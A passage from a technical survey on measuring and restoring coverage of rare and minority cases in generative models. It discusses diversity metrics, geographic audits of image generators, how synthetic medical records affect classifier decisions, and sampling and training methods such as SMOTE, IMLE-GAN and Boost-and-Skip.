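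The researchers then tested how often the Vendi Score agreed with people about images from five generators. It agreed about 65 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of the time where people had counted a large difference. Inception features did well on these images but badly in the pilot. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that Inception features reveal near-identical images well, but don't separate the attribute of interest from other changes, as when the background varies and the animal stays the same.

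A generator can also score better in the feature space it was trained to match. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) compared image generators trained to match features from different networks. The one trained on Inception-like features scored worse than the others on nearly every measure based on CLIP or DINOv2, including coverage, and the paper concludes that its Inception-based score did not reflect its quality in the other feature spaces.

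Some researchers now use DINOv2 for most measurements and keep Inception for comparison with earlier work, as *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) does. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* found generated images less varied than real ones in every feature space it tried, but the choice of network can still affect which groups appear to account for the loss.

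### The Image Retrieval Score

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues treat coverage as a search problem in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024, published at the CVPR conference in 2025). For each generated image, they find the most similar training image. The Image Retrieval Score (IRS) starts from the number of different training images found this way.

Some training images will be missed by chance. If a generator could produce s equally likely matches, n generated images would be expected to find

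s × [1 − (1 − 1/s)ⁿ]

different ones. Even an ideal generator that produced as many images as it had trained on would find only about 63 per cent of them. The researchers therefore estimate the value of s that makes the observed number most likely, and divide it by the size of the training set. Finally, they divide the result by the score that real images achieve, to correct for weaknesses in the features.

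In one example using heart ultrasound, frames from 1,277 real test videos matched 1,159 of 7,465 training videos, which implies a score of 86 per cent, with an interval from 75 to 100 per cent. Synthetic frames matched only 692, which implies a score of 12.3 per cent, or 14.3 per cent of the real score.

The correction is necessary because real images scored well below the ideal with every network tested. The networks also rarely identified the same images as similar. At least five of the nine returned the same match for only 3.4 per cent of ImageNet images and 1.6 per cent of chest X-rays. The table shows how often four of the networks returned the majority match for those images.

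| Network | ImageNet | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 89.4% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | 89.6% | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| Inception | 74.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

CLIP did well on everyday photographs and badly on X-rays, so a network's performance on one type of image is a poor guide to its performance on another. Dombrowski and colleagues chose SwAV, a network trained without labels, because it generally agreed most with the other networks. That agreement doesn't prove SwAV is accurate, since several networks can miss the same things.

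They then scored generators trained on ImageNet, asking each for equal numbers of images from every class.

| Generator | Coverage | Improved Recall | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| DiT-XL/2, 256 pixels | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| EDM-2, smallest | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| MAR, largest | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| EDM-2, second largest | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

No generator exceeded 77 per cent on IRS. The best one had a Coverage of 0.97, about what a perfect generator would get with the usual settings. The formula explains only part of this gap, because IRS used SwAV features and the other two metrics used Inception features. The generators date from 2021 to 2024, so the 77 per cent figure is not evidence about the best models of 2026.

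The IRS estimate assumes that every training image a generator can match is equally likely to be matched. Dombrowski and colleagues' interpretation, that even the best model properly learned only 77 per cent of the data however many images it generates, is therefore too strong. Suppose a generator can match all of 10,000 training images, but 80 per cent of its output matches one half of them and 20 per cent matches the other. After 1,000 generated images, the estimate would be about 74 per cent, although nothing is missing. Mode compression and mode dropping can therefore both lower IRS, which does not distinguish between them.

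The researchers removed whole classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs and checked whether each score fell in proportion. IRS closely followed the share of classes remaining, whereas Coverage was much too high when few classes remained. An auditor can adapt this test to any metric and any group by deleting the group from a sample of real data and scoring the rest as if it were generated. If the score hardly changes, a good score for an actual generator is no evidence that it produces the group.

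### Geographic audits

Audits of how image generators depict different parts of the world show how much the reference data matters. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, were early to measure coverage by region. Their main reference set was GeoDE, which contains photographs taken by residents of six world regions. They used 180 images of each of 27 objects per region, generated matching numbers of images with five models, and measured Coverage in Inception features for each region and for each object within a region.

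When prompts named a region, coverage tended to be lower for Africa, East Asia and West Asia than for Europe and the Americas. The prompt "Car in Africa" produced almost only boxy off-road vehicles in rural or desert settings, which were rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of a region increased coverage for most models and regions.

Adding the region to the prompt generally reduced coverage when GeoDE was the reference set, but it improved the results for Africa with DollarStreet, a collection that deliberately includes poor and remote households. The stereotyped images resembled DollarStreet's photographs more closely. Because neither collection is a random sample of African life, these results can't establish how well the models represent it.

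*DIG In* acknowledges this dependence on the reference images and their number. It also warns that Inception may be better at recognising similarities between Western scenes, because ImageNet has few images from elsewhere.

The coverage result for the same images can depend on which part of the picture the features describe. Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, separated objects from backgrounds in images from one diffusion model. Average coverage was almost identical, at 0.377 for objects and 0.383 for backgrounds. But background coverage was twice as high in the best-covered region as in the worst, Africa, while the ratio between best and worst for objects was 1.2.

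Features of the whole image could hide gaps in background coverage. Some real photographs of African cars in front of plain grey buildings counted as covered because generated images contained similar cars, even though no generated background was close to the real one. Changing prompts from "bag in Europe" to "European bag" raised the lowest regional background coverage from 0.278 to 0.423 but barely changed the lowest regional object coverage.

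Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, avoid reference images altogether. Language models write questions about an object and its surroundings, such as what a house is made of, with a list of possible answers. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then answers them for each image. If the answers to a question have entropy H and the list contains m options, the diversity score is

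(exp(H) − 1) / (m − 1)

The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. For example, in one model's images, 99 per cent of Egyptian houses were made of stone. If there were five possible materials and the other 1 per cent of houses were all brick, the score would be about 0.01.

The study covered 160,000 images from four models, showing ten everyday subjects in 16 countries. Scores for the appearance of the main subject were 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.45 for version 3, 0.40 for version 3.5 and 0.42 for FLUX.1, compared with 0.60 for real GeoDE photographs. FLUX.1 scored only 0.15 for variety in physical condition, because nearly everything in its images looked well maintained.

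Basu and colleagues conclude that variety tends to decline in newer models, though they call the differences modest. *DIG In* likewise found lower coverage in Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in version 1.5. However, in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues, which did not prompt for particular countries, human raters judged the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 at least as diverse as every other model tested, including the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2. Newer models are therefore not always less varied, and four models are too few to separate the effect of age from other differences in design and training.

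*GeoDiv* measures evenness, not coverage, so a generator that perfectly reproduced a country where nine houses in ten are brick would get a low score. The automated answers matched people's in only 86 per cent of cases, and errors can make uniform images look more varied than they are. Still, the method detects differences that general-purpose features miss. Its score for variety in physical condition had a correlation of only 0.06 with the Vendi Score.

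### Measuring coverage within each group

A small group has little effect on an overall score, so an auditor needs to calculate coverage separately for its members. The auditor also has to choose which generated records count. If any generated record can cover a minority patient, majority records near the edge of the minority group may make coverage look better than it is. If only records labelled as minority count, the result depends on whether those labels are right.

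The auditor also has to decide how many generated records to use. *DIG In* generated equal numbers for every combination of object and region, which makes comparisons of variety fairer but does not show how often each group would appear in ordinary use. Measuring the generator's natural output accounts for the group's share, but a low score may then reflect fewer records or less varied ones. Reporting both scores separates the two causes.

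The Vendi Score, like the coverage metrics, depends on sample size. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* proves that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows, and in its experiments the score was still rising at 20,000 images. Drawing repeated samples from the larger group, each the same size as the smaller group, makes comparisons between groups fairer.

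Small groups also have wide margins of error. If a generator covers a proportion p of n real cases, the Wilson method gives an approximate 95 per cent interval, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The next table applies it to an observed coverage of 80 per cent.

| Real cases in the group | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% |
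| 2,000 | 78% to 82% |

With 20 cases, the same coverage result could come from a generator that misses two-fifths of the group or from one that misses less than a tenth. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way takes roughly 250 cases.

The true uncertainty may be larger because the formula treats cases as independent, even though one generated record can cover several neighbouring patients. Generating several batches and resampling the real cases would show how much the score varies.

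Neighbourhoods are also too large in a very small group. Suppose 20 patients are evenly spaced along a line and each one's neighbourhood extends to the fifth-nearest other patient in the group. Three well-placed generated records would cover all 20. Generating more records would not shrink the neighbourhoods, because their size depends on the real patients.

### Combinations of attributes

Results for separate attributes can hide the loss of people with a particular combination of them. If a population contains equal numbers of rural women, urban women, rural men and urban men, a generator could produce only rural women and urban men, in equal numbers. The shares of women and of rural people would both be right, but urban women and rural men, who make up half the population, would be missing.

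Checking every combination of attributes becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. In a table of 10,000 records, six yes/no attributes give 64 combinations, with an average of 156 people in each. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, with fewer than ten people in each on average and far fewer in the rarest. *DIG In* left DollarStreet out of its analysis of objects within regions because some combinations had too few photographs.

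Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Even with a perfect generator, about three of 64 combinations would fall outside a 95 per cent range by chance. An auditor can limit this by choosing the important combinations in advance and reporting the number of real cases in each. Where there are too few cases, merging similar groups or partial pooling gives a steadier estimate but can hide a loss that affects only one of them. In some cases, the auditor can report only that there is not enough data to tell whether the group has survived.

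### Counts, features and the core of a group

An auditor of tabular data can avoid learned features and check which values and combinations appear. Albuquerque and colleagues apply a similar idea to images. They call a set perfectly diverse if every possible value of every relevant attribute appears at least once. They point out that no realistic sample could contain every combination, so they measure only a few selected attributes.

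Counting shows which values are missing, but only for attributes someone has listed, and continuous measurements such as blood pressure have to be divided into bands. A value counts as present if even one record has it, so a group that has lost nearly all its members can still appear covered. Features can reveal variation that nobody labelled, such as an unusual pattern in a scan, but they may not show what the pattern is or whether it matters.

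Neither approach alone checks whether a group has kept both its share of the output and its core, the half of the real group that experts consider most typical. In the earlier Fashion-MNIST experiment, bags kept their share while the most characteristic ones became much rarer. The next table shows how different checks can miss different losses.

| Records per 1,000 | In the group | In its core | Core as a share of the group |
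|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Generator A | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Generator B | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Generator C | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Generators A and C would pass a check that only counts group members. B would pass a check that only measures the core's share of the group, even though it has lost four-fifths of the group. C has plenty of core cases but none of the less typical ones. Measuring coverage within the group should reveal this if the features separate the less typical cases from the core ones.

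Defining the core needs as much care as choosing the features. Hall, Bell and colleagues found that people living in a region often regarded ordinary objects as representative of it, while people elsewhere were more likely to choose stereotypical ones. CLIP scores for the match between an image and a region's name could be 2 to 5 points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, many of them strongly stereotyped, than for real photographs. An auditor who used these scores to define the core could reward a generator for replacing a group's typical members with stereotypes.

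## How lost coverage affects decisions about minority and borderline cases

When organisations train classifiers on generated records, a gap in those records can affect real people. The classifier estimates each new person's risk, and a doctor or loan officer acts if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The gap changes a decision only if it moves someone's estimate across the threshold.

### A missed referral

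Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of symptoms, and 20 of them have an atypical form of a disease. A hospital refers patients for further tests if their estimated risk is above 15 per cent. A classifier trained on the real records puts the risk for this pattern at 20 per cent, so the hospital refers all 100.

Suppose a generator reproduces all 80 healthy patients but only 8 of the 20 with the disease. A classifier trained on its output puts the risk at 8/88, or about 9 per cent. The hospital then refers nobody with this pattern, and all 20 patients with the disease miss the tests. Losing just 6 of the 20 records would have had the same effect, because 14/94 is slightly below the 15 per cent threshold for referral.

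Overall accuracy would not reveal the error, because referring nobody is correct for 80 of the 100 patients and referring everybody is correct for only 20. But a 15 per cent threshold implies that missing one sick patient is as bad as about 5.7 unnecessary referrals (0.85/0.15). By that standard, referring nobody, which misses 20 sick patients, does as much harm as about 113 unnecessary referrals, while referring everybody causes only 80.

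The effect depends on which records disappear. If the generator had also kept only 40 per cent of the healthy patients, 8 of the 40 remaining records would show the disease and the estimate would still be 20 per cent, but it would be less reliable. With a true risk of 20 per cent, the observed rate falls below 15 per cent in about 8 per cent of random samples of 100 records and about 16 per cent of samples of 40.

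### Borderline cases

If a generator keeps all the healthy patients with a given pattern but only a fraction ρ of those with the disease, a true risk of p becomes

p′ = ρp / (ρp + 1 − p)

In the example, ρ is 0.4, so the estimate for any pattern with a true risk between 15 and about 31 per cent would fall below the threshold. Patients with these patterns are borderline cases, meaning a realistic error in the estimate would change the decision. A patient with a true risk of 60 per cent is not borderline, because the estimate would fall to 37.5 per cent and the hospital would still refer them.

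Borderline patients can come from any group, and many minority patients are far from the threshold. Borderline and minority cases overlap if the atypical form of the disease is more common in a minority, or if a group has so few records that its estimates are unreliable.

If the same fraction of sick patients disappeared from every pattern, the classifier would still rank patients in the same order, so AUROC, which measures only ranking, would stay the same even though many decisions changed. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild version of this for a COVID-19 classifier run on real and synthetic chest CT scans. AUROC was 0.9996 on the real scans and 0.9985 on the synthetic ones, while the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell from 0.984 to 0.949. MCC compares yes/no predictions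 with actual diagnoses and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

In a related comparison, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.24 reduced the gap in MCC from 0.047 to 0.026, so part of the gap was due to the threshold. The comparison pooled all patients, so it is only indirect evidence about borderline cases.

### When synthetic health records replace real ones

Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, tested how replacing real records with synthetic ones affects ethnic groups. They used five generators on a heart attack dataset and a diabetes dataset, and ran each generator 150 times. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on records withheld from the generators.

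BayesBoost is a graphical model that deliberately produces extra records for under-represented groups, and the other four generators are deep models. The next table shows the results for one type of classifier on the diabetes data and how well each generator reproduced the sizes of ethnic groups in a sample of its output.

| Training records | Accuracy | AUROC | Ethnic groups in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
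| Real | 0.906 | 0.951 | – |
| BayesBoost | 0.882 | 0.947 | Some minorities nearly doubled |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.840 | 0.900 | Some groups missing |
| DECAF | 0.601 | 0.512 | Some groups missing |
| CTGAN | 0.545 | 0.500 | Close to the real shares |
| CopulaGAN | 0.542 | 0.503 | Close to the real shares |

CTGAN and CopulaGAN, the two generators that best preserved the group shares, produced records from which a classifier could learn almost nothing about diabetes. One common measure of fairness, the ratio of accuracy between groups, did not reveal this. Most of these ratios were between 0.96 and 1.04, probably because guessing is about equally accurate for every group.

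A stricter measure, equalised odds, compares how often the classifier detects the disease in each group and how often it raises a false alarm. The variational autoencoder did best on this measure. Its ratios between white and Asian patients in the diabetes data ranged from 0.98 to 1.10, compared with 1.20 to 1.36 for BayesBoost and as much as 2.17 for CopulaGAN.

One possible reason a generator could omit whole groups and still preserve fairness is that the same symptoms indicated the disease in every group, so a classifier could learn about the missing patients from everyone else. Simulations in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) are consistent with this explanation. When the link between patients' characteristics and the outcome was the same in two groups, adding or reweighting data for the smaller group only added noise.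 When the link differed, simple rebalancing improved predictions for the smaller group, although CTGAN helped much less.

Enlarging minority groups did not guarantee equal treatment either. In the heart data, BayesBoost's equalised-odds ratios relative to Asian patients were 1.50 to 1.71 for Black patients and 0.46 to 0.60 for patients recorded as "other".

The study has important weaknesses. The heart data it treated as real was itself synthetic, derived from primary-care records. The paper also numbers the ethnic groups inconsistently, so it is unclear exactly which ones the autoencoder omitted. The diabetes test set had only about 376 patients across all groups, and repeating the generation 150 times does not make up for the shortage of real patients.

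Salarian and colleagues also tried to correct their GANs' distortion of many subgroups of intensive-care patients. Their method, MedEqualizer, finds every combination of age, race and gender with fewer than 150 patients and adds synthetic records until each has 150. Before records are added, a distribution check and a classifier screen out those that look unrealistic. The researchers then retrained each GAN on the enlarged data, divided the subgroups further by survival, and counted how many made up less than 80 per cent of their real share in the GAN's output.

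| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 21 | 16 |
| MedGAN | 25 | 12 |
| HealthGAN | 24 | 13 |

The study left the effect on classifiers to future work, so it does not establish whether better shares lead to better decisions. Both studies used stored records, and neither followed patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, so the link between a changed estimate and harm to a patient remains an inference.

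### When generated data helps minorities

There is also evidence that generated data can improve results for under-represented groups. An early example is *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* (2022), which generated intensive-care records for chosen patient groups and reported fairer classifiers in some settings.

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on a mix of real and synthetic images in three fields of medicine. Their diffusion models could generate images for a chosen diagnosis and, in some versions, a chosen sex or hospital. They tested the classifiers on real images.

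For chest X-rays from a source absent from the classifiers' training data, average AUROC rose by 5.2 per cent and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6 per cent. In one test on skin conditions, the training data included at most 100 images from the under-represented sex. Adding synthetic images raised the detection rate for three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, by 27.3 per cent on images similar to the training data and by 63.5 per cent on images from a different population.

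These improvements are relative, and their size depends on the comparison. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, the best method with synthetic images was 48.5 per cent more accurate than a plain classifier, but only 3.2 per cent more accurate than one trained on real images with randomly altered colours. The diffusion models also learned from extra images without diagnoses. In the skin study, some of these images came from the same populations as the harder tests, so the extra real data may account for part of the benefit.

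In the CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on real scans and used prompts that stated age, sex and diagnosis. They generated 40,000 images, divided equally among all 20 combinations. The table shows MCC across ten groups defined by age and sex.

| Training images | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced selection of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
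| 500 real mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

The third and fifth rows use almost the same data, but the result for the worst group was more than three times as high when the real images came last. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns general features from the synthetic images and then corrects them using the real ones. In a mixture with 80 synthetic images for every real one, the real images have too little influence to correct those features. But when the synthetic images had the same uneven group shares as the real ones, classifiers trained on them first did worse than the classifier trained only on real images, however much real data followed.

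The claim that this method needs only a hundredth of the real data is misleading, because the generator had already learned from 62,829 other real images. The test images also appear to overlap with those images, which could have favoured classifiers trained on the generator's output. The balance across ages is also uncertain, because a separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only 33 to 37 per cent of synthetic images, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

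Kumar and Rose's study of heart failure was much less encouraging. They trained classifiers to predict in-hospital deaths and tested them on 37,008 later hospital stays at Stanford. Before training, they used CTGAN or one of three simpler methods to give every known racial group as much weight as the largest. In the earlier Stanford data, this meant expanding 79 stays by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, about 2 of which ended in death, to 13,098.

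None of the methods consistently improved AUROC within groups, and some made it worse. With CTGAN and a threshold of 50 per cent, the share of deaths that some classifiers predicted rose by 4 to 13 percentage points in some groups. This improvement disappeared when Kumar and Rose chose thresholds that maximised accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold because only about 5 per cent of patients died. An established risk equation was 93 to 96 per cent accurate on the same patients while predicting no deaths. A hospital that wanted to avoid missing patients at risk of dying would probably choose a much lower threshold, and the study does not show how well CTGAN would work at that threshold.

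### Why the results differ

In the referral example, synthetic records replaced the real ones. The more successful studies kept real data, but keeping it is not always enough. If the hospital combined its 100 real records with the 88 synthetic ones, 28 of the 188 would show the disease. The estimate would be 14.9 per cent, and the hospital would still refer nobody.

In the successful studies, researchers also controlled how many images they generated for each group. If the hospital requested 20 sick and 80 healthy patients with the symptom pattern, the estimate would return to 20 per cent. But the hospital can do this only if it knows about the pattern and has labelled it. Requesting more women or more older patients would not restore an atypical form of the disease that the generator tends to omit within those groups.

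Testing on real patients can reveal such a failure, but the result may not apply elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that fairness achieved on familiar data did not carry over to data from different settings.

Kumar and Rose kept their real data, generated records by group and tested on real patients, yet saw little benefit. One likely reason is that some groups had very few real cases. Image generators may also have an advantage because they can learn general visual features from large collections of other images, while a generator for hospital tables usually has only the table to learn from.

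### Testing a classifier on synthetic patients

A classifier's performance on small groups is also hard to measure, because few of their members appear in the test data. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called 3S-Testing, which trains a generator on the real test set, produces many more records for each small group, and measures the classifier's performance on those records.

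Generating synthetic test data for a small group adds no new information about the group, but it can reduce random error in estimates for that group. The generator learns relationships from the whole test set and applies them to the small group. The estimates improve if those relationships also hold within the group.

The researchers compared estimates from small real test sets and from synthetic test sets with results on a much larger set of real records. They used five datasets, including US census incomes and bank records, so the evidence extends beyond health care. But these were standard research datasets, and the study did not examine decisions by an actual lender or employer.

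The next table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of classifier and five population groups. In this version, the generator learned from the classifier's training data, which was larger than the test set.

| Group's share of records | Real test set | Synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 9% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 0.8 |
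| 1% | 7.7 | 2.2 |

The synthetic data gave better estimates for the three smallest groups and worse ones for the others. For combinations of two attributes, such as race and sex, van Breugel and colleagues report an average error of 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with real data. A shortage of records cannot fully explain the 20.3-point error, because the comparison excluded combinations with fewer than 100 real records, and with 100 records the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 5 points.

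The CT study found a similar pattern. For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real test set, the average error in MCC was 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with real ones. For larger groups, the error was lower with real images, at 0.070, than with synthetic ones, at 0.178.

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of synthetic data to evaluate models on 32 groups of intensive-care patients, defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The best generator gave more accurate estimates of model performance than a small real sample in 72 to 84 per cent of groups, depending on the dataset and the outcome.

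However, both of these studies gave the synthetic data an advantage. In the intensive-care study, the generator was trained on the same records that served as the correct answer. In the CT study, it was trained on about 72 per cent of the images in the pool that supplied the correct answer. An auditor with only the small sample could not train such a generator. The main experiments on 3S-Testing are a fairer test because the generator was trained only on the small test set.

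The intensive-care study also found that synthetic data can work well for training classifiers but less well for testing them. With one generator, training on synthetic records reduced AUROC by only about 0.003, while testing on them gave an AUROC that was off by about 0.019. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to generators averaging out rare modes. A classifier can adapt to the smoother data during training, but not after its decision boundary has been learned from real patients.

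### Why agreement between generators can mislead

3S-Testing can show how uncertain its estimates are by training several generators from different random starting points. It evaluates the classifier on each generator's output, then reports the average result plus or minus two standard deviations. Across the five datasets, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower and contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the real test set. For groups with fewer than ten real records, the intervals became so wide that van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data.

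The method measures only disagreement between generators. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its average error, and disagreement between generators does not measure the average error. Generators that have the same design and learn from the same records may all omit the same patients.

Suppose that 80 other patients in the referral example have the typical form of the disease, and that the classifier detects all of them but none of the 20 with the atypical form, so it detects 80 per cent of real cases. If ten generators each reproduce all 80 typical patients but only 8 atypical ones, the classifier's detection rate will be 80/88, or 91 per cent, on every synthetic test set. The interval across the ten sets will have zero width and will exclude the true rate of 80 per cent.

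Similarly, in one of van Breugel and colleagues' own comparisons, the estimated accuracy for a group with 9 per cent of the records was wrong by an average of 17.64 points, but this error varied by only about 0.29 points between runs. If the members of an ensemble agreed as closely as these runs did, the ensemble's interval would extend only about 0.6 points on either side of an estimate that was nearly 18 points off. An auditor could not have spotted the problem from group size either, because the errors for two much smaller groups were only about 1 point.

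Using generators with different designs could reveal some of these errors, but not those caused by gaps in the shared training records. Even a few real cases from outside those records are a better check. If a classifier missed all ten of ten newly collected patients with the atypical form, that would be strong evidence of a problem, even if it had done well on the synthetic test sets.

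## Methods for restoring rare cases, and what they cost

Developers can try to restore rare cases by changing the training data, the training procedure or how they sample from the finished model. These methods have three aims, which papers often treat as one. Matching means reproducing the real distribution, including its rare cases. Equalising means giving chosen groups equal shares. Rare-sample seeking means producing more cases from low-density regions than the real data contains.

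The hospital in the first section had 9,500 majority records, 400 minority records of type A and 100 of type B. A generator that matched this distribution would keep those proportions, while one that equalised the majority and minority groups would produce 5,000 majority records, 4,000 of type A and 1,000 of type B. The equalised output's total variation distance from the real data would be 0.45, fifteen times that of the compressed output described there. A generator that favoured rare samples might produce type B patients and unusual members of the majority, but few typical type A patients.

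The right aim depends on how the records will be used. Equalised records may help train a classifier, but they would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how common a disease is.

### Changing the training data

SMOTE, a method from 2002 that is still widely used, creates new minority records by interpolation:

x_new = x + u(x′ − x)

Here x is a real minority record, x′ is one of its nearest minority neighbours (often one of the nearest five), and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If x is a 40-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 120, x′ is a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 160, and u is 0.25, the new patient is 45 with a blood pressure of 130.

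SMOTE creates each new record between two existing ones, so it cannot extend a group's range. It also tends to make the group more uniform. If it paired records at random, the new ones would have only two-thirds of the original variance. It pairs close neighbours instead, which loses less variance.

Reweighting creates no new training records. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, use a small reference set with the desired balance. A classifier learns to distinguish reference examples from training examples, and its output gives an estimate of the weight

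w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_train(x)

The generator then trains on the full dataset, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight. The training examples themselves need no group labels.

Large weights make the data less informative. Giving the hospital's two groups equal total weight would require a weight of 10 for each minority record and about 0.53 for each majority record. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², would then fall from 10,000 to about 1,900.

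CTGAN, a GAN for tables, uses conditional sampling. At each training step it picks a categorical column at random, then a category from that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, and trains on real records from that category. For a column with 9,500 majority and 500 minority records, it would pick the minority category about 40 per cent of the time.

The generator receives the chosen category as an input, so drawing categories at their real frequencies can in principle restore the true shares. This does not always work. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, CTGAN produced too many of the rarer outcomes.

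### Changing the training procedure

An ordinary GAN has no direct way to find a mode that it never produces. Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, address this by reversing the direction of matching, so that each real example claims a generated one. Their method, IMLE-GAN, adds a second loss to the usual GAN loss:

average over real x of minᵢ ‖F(G(zᵢ)) − F(x)‖²

G(zᵢ) is the image that the generator makes from random code zᵢ, and F converts an image into features. Training works as follows.

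1. The generator produces a large pool of images from random codes.
2. Each real image claims the most similar image in the pool.
3. Training moves each claimed image closer to the real image that claimed it, while the GAN loss keeps the output realistic.
4. Every few passes through the data, the method draws a new pool and repeats the matching.

The loss also covers codes at random points between two matched ones, which discourages the generator from learning only the matched codes. To protect a particular minority, a developer matches codes only to that group's images and applies the GAN loss to all images. Yu and colleagues built the method on StyleGAN2 and trained it on 30,000 celebrity photographs. They report better coverage of both training images and new ones than earlier methods achieved, and say that the minority version works with only a small drop in overall performance.

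This loss is better suited to mode dropping than to compression, because it can match several real images to the same generated one. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the data but only 0.5 per cent of the output, a pool of 10,000 generated images would still contain about 50 from the group, and the loss could match every real member to one of them.

*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* instead trains several generators in sequence. Each new round gives more weight to real examples that the previous generator covered too thinly. The final model picks one of the generators at random for each sample. If one of five generators gave a 5 per cent group its full share and the others omitted it, the group would make up 1 per cent of the combined output, so it would be compressed rather than dropped. A later generator can make up the difference by producing too many cases from the group, but the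 developer has to train and store all five. Training a separate model for each group takes similar computing and storage, and also requires group labels.

Newer methods let rare classes borrow from common ones. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, add two losses to the training of a class-conditional diffusion model. The first is

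(t/T) ‖ε(x,t,c) − ε(x,t,∅)‖²

where ε is the model's estimate of the noise in image x at step t of T, c is the class and ∅ means no class. It makes the two estimates more alike, especially at high noise levels. Images of different classes look similar there, so a rare class can use the broad layouts that the model has learned from common ones. The second loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of different images, calculated without class labels, so that rare-class images become less alike.

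Chen and colleagues report more varied and realistic images for rare classes without lowering quality for common ones. Their first training loss should also weaken guidance at high noise levels, because it reduces the difference between the conditional and unconditional estimates, which classifier-free guidance amplifies. It is harder to establish whether the variety borrowed from common classes is correct. Red wine, one of the rare classes in their long-tailed version of ImageNet, had only 13 training images, which give little evidence of how much real pictures of red wine vary.

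### Steering a diffusion model towards sparse regions

Sampling methods leave the trained network unchanged. They include StayFair, which stabilises group shares, and verbalized sampling, which prompts a language model for several answers with their probabilities. The methods below instead target rare samples.

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-Density Regions Using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag and colleagues (2022) use a classifier to steer each image away from typical examples of its class. A second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, keeps the images realistic.

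Minority guidance (2023) adds noise to real images and uses the diffusion model to remove it. Unusual features tend to disappear in the process, so an image that changes a lot is probably rare. A classifier learns to predict the size of this change from a noisy image, and its gradient then steers new images towards large predicted changes.

Self-guided minority sampling (2024) needs no classifier. At intervals during generation, the model estimates the finished image, adds noise to that estimate and estimates the image again. The sampler steers towards images for which the two estimates differ. This requires computing gradients through the diffusion network, which takes extra time and memory.

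An alternative is to raise the temperature, which for a diffusion model means dividing the score by a number above 1. *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) proves that this does not generally produce the flattened distribution one would expect from raising the temperature of a language model. In the paper's tests, the method was also fragile, because small changes in temperature moved images away from the noisy data the network was trained on.

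### How Boost-and-Skip works

Boost-and-Skip makes two changes to ordinary sampling.

1. It draws the starting noise from a bell curve with variance γ² instead of 1, where γ is greater than 1. Extreme starting points become more common.
2. It skips the first few denoising steps, so that the starting point has more influence on the finished image.

The rest of the process is unchanged. It must add fresh random noise at each step, which gradually corrects the excess in the starting noise. A deterministic sampler carries the excess through to the final image.

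If the data follow a bell curve with variance v in some direction, the output's variance in that direction is

v + α²v²(γ² − s)/s², where s = 1 + α²(v − 1)

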